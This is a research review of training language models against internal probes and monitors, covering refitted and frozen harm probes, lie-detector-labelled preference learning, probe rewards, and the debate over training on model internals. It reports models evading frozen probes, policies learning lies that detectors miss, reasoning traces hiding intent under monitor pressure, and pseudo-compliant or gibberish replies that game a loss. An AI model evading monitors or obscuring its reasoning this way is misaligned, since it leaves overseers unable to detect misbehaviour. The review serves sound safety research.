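At each of up to 50 training steps, the model writes replies to eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The probe scores the hidden state at layer 19 for every token $t$ of those replies. The trainer then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big),$$

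where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of reply tokens and $K$ is the number of probes. With one probe, a token that scores 2 adds a loss of 3, a token at −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term covers only answers to ordinary benign instructions. It protects general ability without holding the model to its old answers to harmful requests, as the penalty in GRPO can.

The simplest detector is a single linear probe. The most elaborate passes the hidden state through a nonlinear layer, applies 16 probes to the output, and classifies the token as benign only if all 16 scores are negative. The outputs for tokens classified as benign therefore lie in a polytope, a region with flat sides.

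The researchers compared freezing the probes during training, continuing to fit them after every model update, and replacing them after every update with new probes fitted from scratch. Refitting always used the original labelled replies, with hidden states recomputed by the current model.

When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on StrongREJECT stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful replies. The hidden states for harmful and benign text had shifted together across the fixed boundary, much like the uniform shift described above. The two were still easy to separate, but the old boundary no longer separated them.

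Refitting the probe prevents this, because the boundary moves along with the hidden states. To fool a refitted probe without changing its output, the model would have to represent harmful and benign text almost identically, which is a much bigger change. During training, the refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90° from their initial direction.

The table shows StrongREJECT scores on 40 requests from ClearHarm. "Refitted" means the researchers continued fitting the same probes. DPO is direct preference optimisation on 750 pairs of replies.

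| Model and training | Plain request | GCG | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, refitted linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, refitted polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, abliterated | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama, before abliteration | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
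| Llama, DPO | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Llama, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama, refitted linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama, refitted polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Refitting made a large difference on both models, and fitting new probes from scratch had a broadly similar effect. The smaller differences are less reliable, since the Llama model trained with a refitted linear probe scores 0.22 here but 0.35 on the same plain requests in another of the study's tables.

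The GCG results are also weak evidence of robustness. Both starting models gave less harmful replies under the attack than when asked directly, so the attack did not work well on them. Neither attack took the probe training into account, and the researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

### Few harmful replies and almost no refusals

The models trained with refitted probes hardly ever refused. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts. GPT-5-mini and a few simple rules sorted the rest into categories, and three of these replaced most of the harmful answers:

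- Soft refusals steer the request towards something harmless without declining it. Asked for a bomb tutorial, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.
- Pseudo-compliance looks like a harmful answer but contains nothing usable. A request for a program to break into a secure network might get an empty program with a comment where the code should be.
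- Disrupted text is repetitive, empty or meaningless. Asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, the model announced one and then listed the numbers from 1 to 61. Disrupted text was a large share of the replies, particularly from Mistral.

A few replies were completely off topic, such as one that answered a request about counterfeit money with thoughts on the beauty of nature. In another reply, the model called manipulating someone into suicide "a wonderful topic", then gave advice on supporting a person in distress.

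Much of this follows from the loss, which is zero for any text whose hidden states fall on the benign side of the probe, whether that text is a considerate refusal, a recipe or a string of numbers. It doesn't reward the model for recognising the request, refusing or offering help. The two starting models rarely refused, so they had little refusal behaviour to fall back on. A probe penalty alone can therefore make harmful answers rare without teaching refusal. To get refusals, a trainer has to add example replies or a reward that scores good refusals above gibberish.

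Neither StrongREJECT nor the study's over-refusal test exposes the problem. StrongREJECT gives broken text a low harm score too. In the over-refusal test, GPT-4 found refusals in at most 6% of replies to 250 safe XSTest prompts, but a model that seldom refuses anything will do well on that measure. A recipe given in reply to an innocent question about explosives could count as compliance. Grading whether the replies answered the safe prompts would have been more informative.

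General ability held up fairly well. The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original average on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some individual scores still fell. With either refitted detector, Llama's IFEval score dropped from 0.58 to 0.51.

The models' new safety resisted abliteration but was easily lost in further training. Abliterating the models again changed their StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, as one would expect of models that do not depend on refusing, while abliteration raised ordinary Llama 3's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations raised the polytope-trained Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of Llama with its original refusal training barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. Customers who fine-tune such a polytope-trained model could therefore remove its safety without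 intending to.

A second experiment, on honesty, worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with refitted probes for deception and tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a polytope of linear probes, and the answers stayed coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model objected that the animal was real.

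The difference may be because Qwen already gave honest answers nearly half the time, so it had a good alternative. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 questions they report results on.

### What a fresh probe can still detect

Even if training defeats one probe, developers may be able to fit another. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that new linear probes, fitted after training with refitted detectors, had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. The new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty.

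The frozen runs produced almost the same numbers for harmfulness, even though those models kept giving harmful answers. A good score for a fresh probe therefore shows that the model still represents harm, not that it behaves well. Fitting a fresh probe also requires new or stored labels. A developer who kept using the original probe on the frozen runs would have seen a loss of zero and a model that looked safe.

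The main test used replies from a dataset, and one follow-up test used replies written by the original model. A stricter test would use the harmful replies that the trained model still writes, because a monitor has to catch those. They may differ from older examples because training against a probe did not eliminate them.

A high probe score also may not mean that the probe has detected harmful content. In one case, a trained Llama model answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest score to the word "bomb" in that reply. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still visible in the hidden states. It could equally be a false alarm triggered by the word itself, as happens when probes flag safe prompts in XSTest.

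### Lie detectors that only label the data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a less direct use of a probe. Their lie detector helped label a dataset, and the policy then learned from the labels. The detector never scored the policy's own hidden states and supplied no gradient.

The dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each gives the model background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector is a logistic regression fitted to 5% of the examples, using hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

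Cundy and Gleave assumed that people labelling the rest would like a convincing lie better than an unwelcome truth unless the detector warned them. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. If $R_t$ and $R_d$ are the values of the truthful and deceptive replies, the labeller prefers the truth with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}.$$

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie should beat the truth 12% of the time by this formula, although Cundy and Gleave give a figure of about 5%.

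A reward model trained on the resulting preferences supplied the reward for GRPO. The outcome depended heavily on the detector's recall, the share of lies it caught. The policy was deceptive in 8% of its replies when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. Lying rates rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once recall fell below roughly 70 to 75%.

A simple calculation shows that these policies had learned more than to lie at random. If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies, an average lie is worth

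$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q.$$

This exceeds the value of the truth only when $q$ is below one third. At a recall of 57%, an average lie is worth 0.29 and the truth is worth 1, yet the policy lied almost every time because it had learned the kinds of lie that the detector missed. The detector read only the original model's hidden states, so the policy must have evaded it through wording alone. A policy can therefore learn to evade a detector even when $\nabla R$ is left out of the update.

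Direct preference optimisation was much safer here. It kept deception below 25% for realistic detectors, probably because it trains on fixed pairs of replies. GRPO samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score well. This exploration can help a policy find good refusals, but it can also help it find lies that the detector misses, which training can then make more common.

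The strength of the KL penalty also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to around 90% of replies being undetected lies. At the weakest setting, they all followed one template. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties, so this protection may not be available in practice.

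The paper recommends detectors with recall above 90%, training on fixed data, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor kept out of training. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same recall, presumably because it had learned the detector's gaps more precisely.

Refusal rewards can have the same structure. If the reward is a helpfulness score minus a penalty when an intent classifier flags the reply, the highest-scoring reply to a harmful request is a useful answer that the classifier misses. The classifier therefore needs high recall on the harmful replies that the policy will learn to write, and its recall on those may be far lower than on a benchmark.

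### A probe reward that did not lead to evasion

*Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes directly as a reward in reinforcement learning to reduce false claims in long answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B, and the policy improved.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search and trained probes to predict its verdicts. One pair of probes finds claims in an answer and estimates whether they are false. The policy then maintains, retracts or corrects each suspect claim, and another pair of probes estimates how well it did this. The reward multiplies this estimate by two scores for the text, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so the policy cannot earn a high reward by writing nonsense that the probes rate highly.

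During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of the frozen original model as it processed the policy's text. The researchers trained the policy for 360 steps with CISPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also sampled 32 possible corrections each time and used the probes to choose the best. This is good evidence that probe scores can be useful, but weaker evidence about what training on them does to a policy.

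Several checks suggest that the trained policy did not exploit the reward in simple ways. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it had not just learned to make fewer claims. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of comparisons, which suggests that general quality was unchanged. The reward probes also chose corrections equally well from the hidden states of both models, so there was little sign of drift.

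Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results. If the policy had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, Gemini's evaluation would have missed it, but the researchers also checked samples by hand. They think correcting a claim was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probe, but accept that more training could change this.

Cost is still a strong reason to use probes. Computing rewards with them cost about \$3,800 for the first 300 steps, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about \$344,000.

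### Whether to train on model internals at all

Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on what an interpretability tool finds inside it. Developers use the tool to discover misbehavior, and training on its readings teaches the model to defeat it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

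Most of the evidence Mowshowitz discusses comes from OpenAI experiments that put a monitor of the model's reasoning traces into the reward. This helped at first, but with more training the model learned to hide its intent in those traces. Mowshowitz also worries about using a monitor indirectly, because developers who fix only the faults it finds may be selecting for the faults it cannot find. The frozen-probe runs and the policies that learned undetectable lies both fit this prediction closely.

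Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in February 2026 that developers should at least study the technique. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes his main argument, that all alignment training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, such as a judge's opinion of the output, and policies can exploit those proxies too. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Which is safer is an empirical question that researchers have yet to answer. Some goals may also be easier to specify using the model's internals, such as acting for the right reasons and not just because it knows someone is watching.

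The best argument against training a model on its own probe is that doing so can remove evidence of a problem. Developers can look for problems in a model's outputs, then its reasoning, then its hidden states. If they train on outputs and the model learns to look good, its hidden states may still reveal the problem. But they may have nothing left to check if they have trained on the hidden states too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts that a monitor is much more useful for evaluation if it wasn't used in training, but still leans towards training on some monitors and keeping others back.

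That compromise requires monitors that fail in different ways. A second linear probe fitted to the same examples would probably miss many of the same cases as the first. A probe for a different property, or a method that reads the hidden states in another way, would be a better check. Nobody yet knows how much learning to evade one tool helps a model evade others.

Refitting the probe during training sharpens the disagreement because it is more effective than using a frozen probe but poses a greater risk to interpretability. A frozen probe penalises one direction, so a developer can look for the same information elsewhere afterwards. A trainer who refits the probe after every update penalises each new direction in which harm becomes readable. Over time, that could push the model to represent harm in a form that no simple probe can read.

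The September study found little damage of this kind. The largest fall in AUROC for fresh probes on its main test was 0.04, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step. But the study trained on only 800 replies (50 steps of 16 prompts), and training at the scale of a commercial model would apply far more pressure.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that even training only on outputs can make reasoning traces less revealing, in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Such reasoning also makes a safe answer more likely, so the reward for the answer reinforces that reasoning too. Mowshowitz's rule may still be safer, but following it does not guarantee that a monitor will keep working.

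Other proposals try to change how the monitor's output affects the weights. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by Steven Byrnes (2026), agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but defends a different design, loosely modelled on the brain, which stores beliefs and desires separately. The monitor reads the beliefs, and the reward updates only the desires, so no gradient directly alters what the monitor reads. In a later correction, Byrnes conceded that this system could still produce, by chance, a deception that the monitor misses and then learn to repeat it. GRPO keeps the part of the gradient that allows this kind of learning.

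Goodfire's *intentional design* is a proposal to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from a piece of training data, then intervene to change what it learns. This need not involve rewarding the model for a low probe score. However, developers must understand the parts of the model they are changing, and unwanted learning could move into the parts they do not understand.

The case for training on internals is weaker for refusal than for honesty. The text of a reply usually shows whether it gives dangerous instructions, whereas a lie may look exactly like the truth. Ablations by Luo and colleagues suggest that hidden states can still add something. But a developer who can reward refusals with a text judge gives up less by reserving the harm probe for monitoring than one who has no other way to recognise the behavior.
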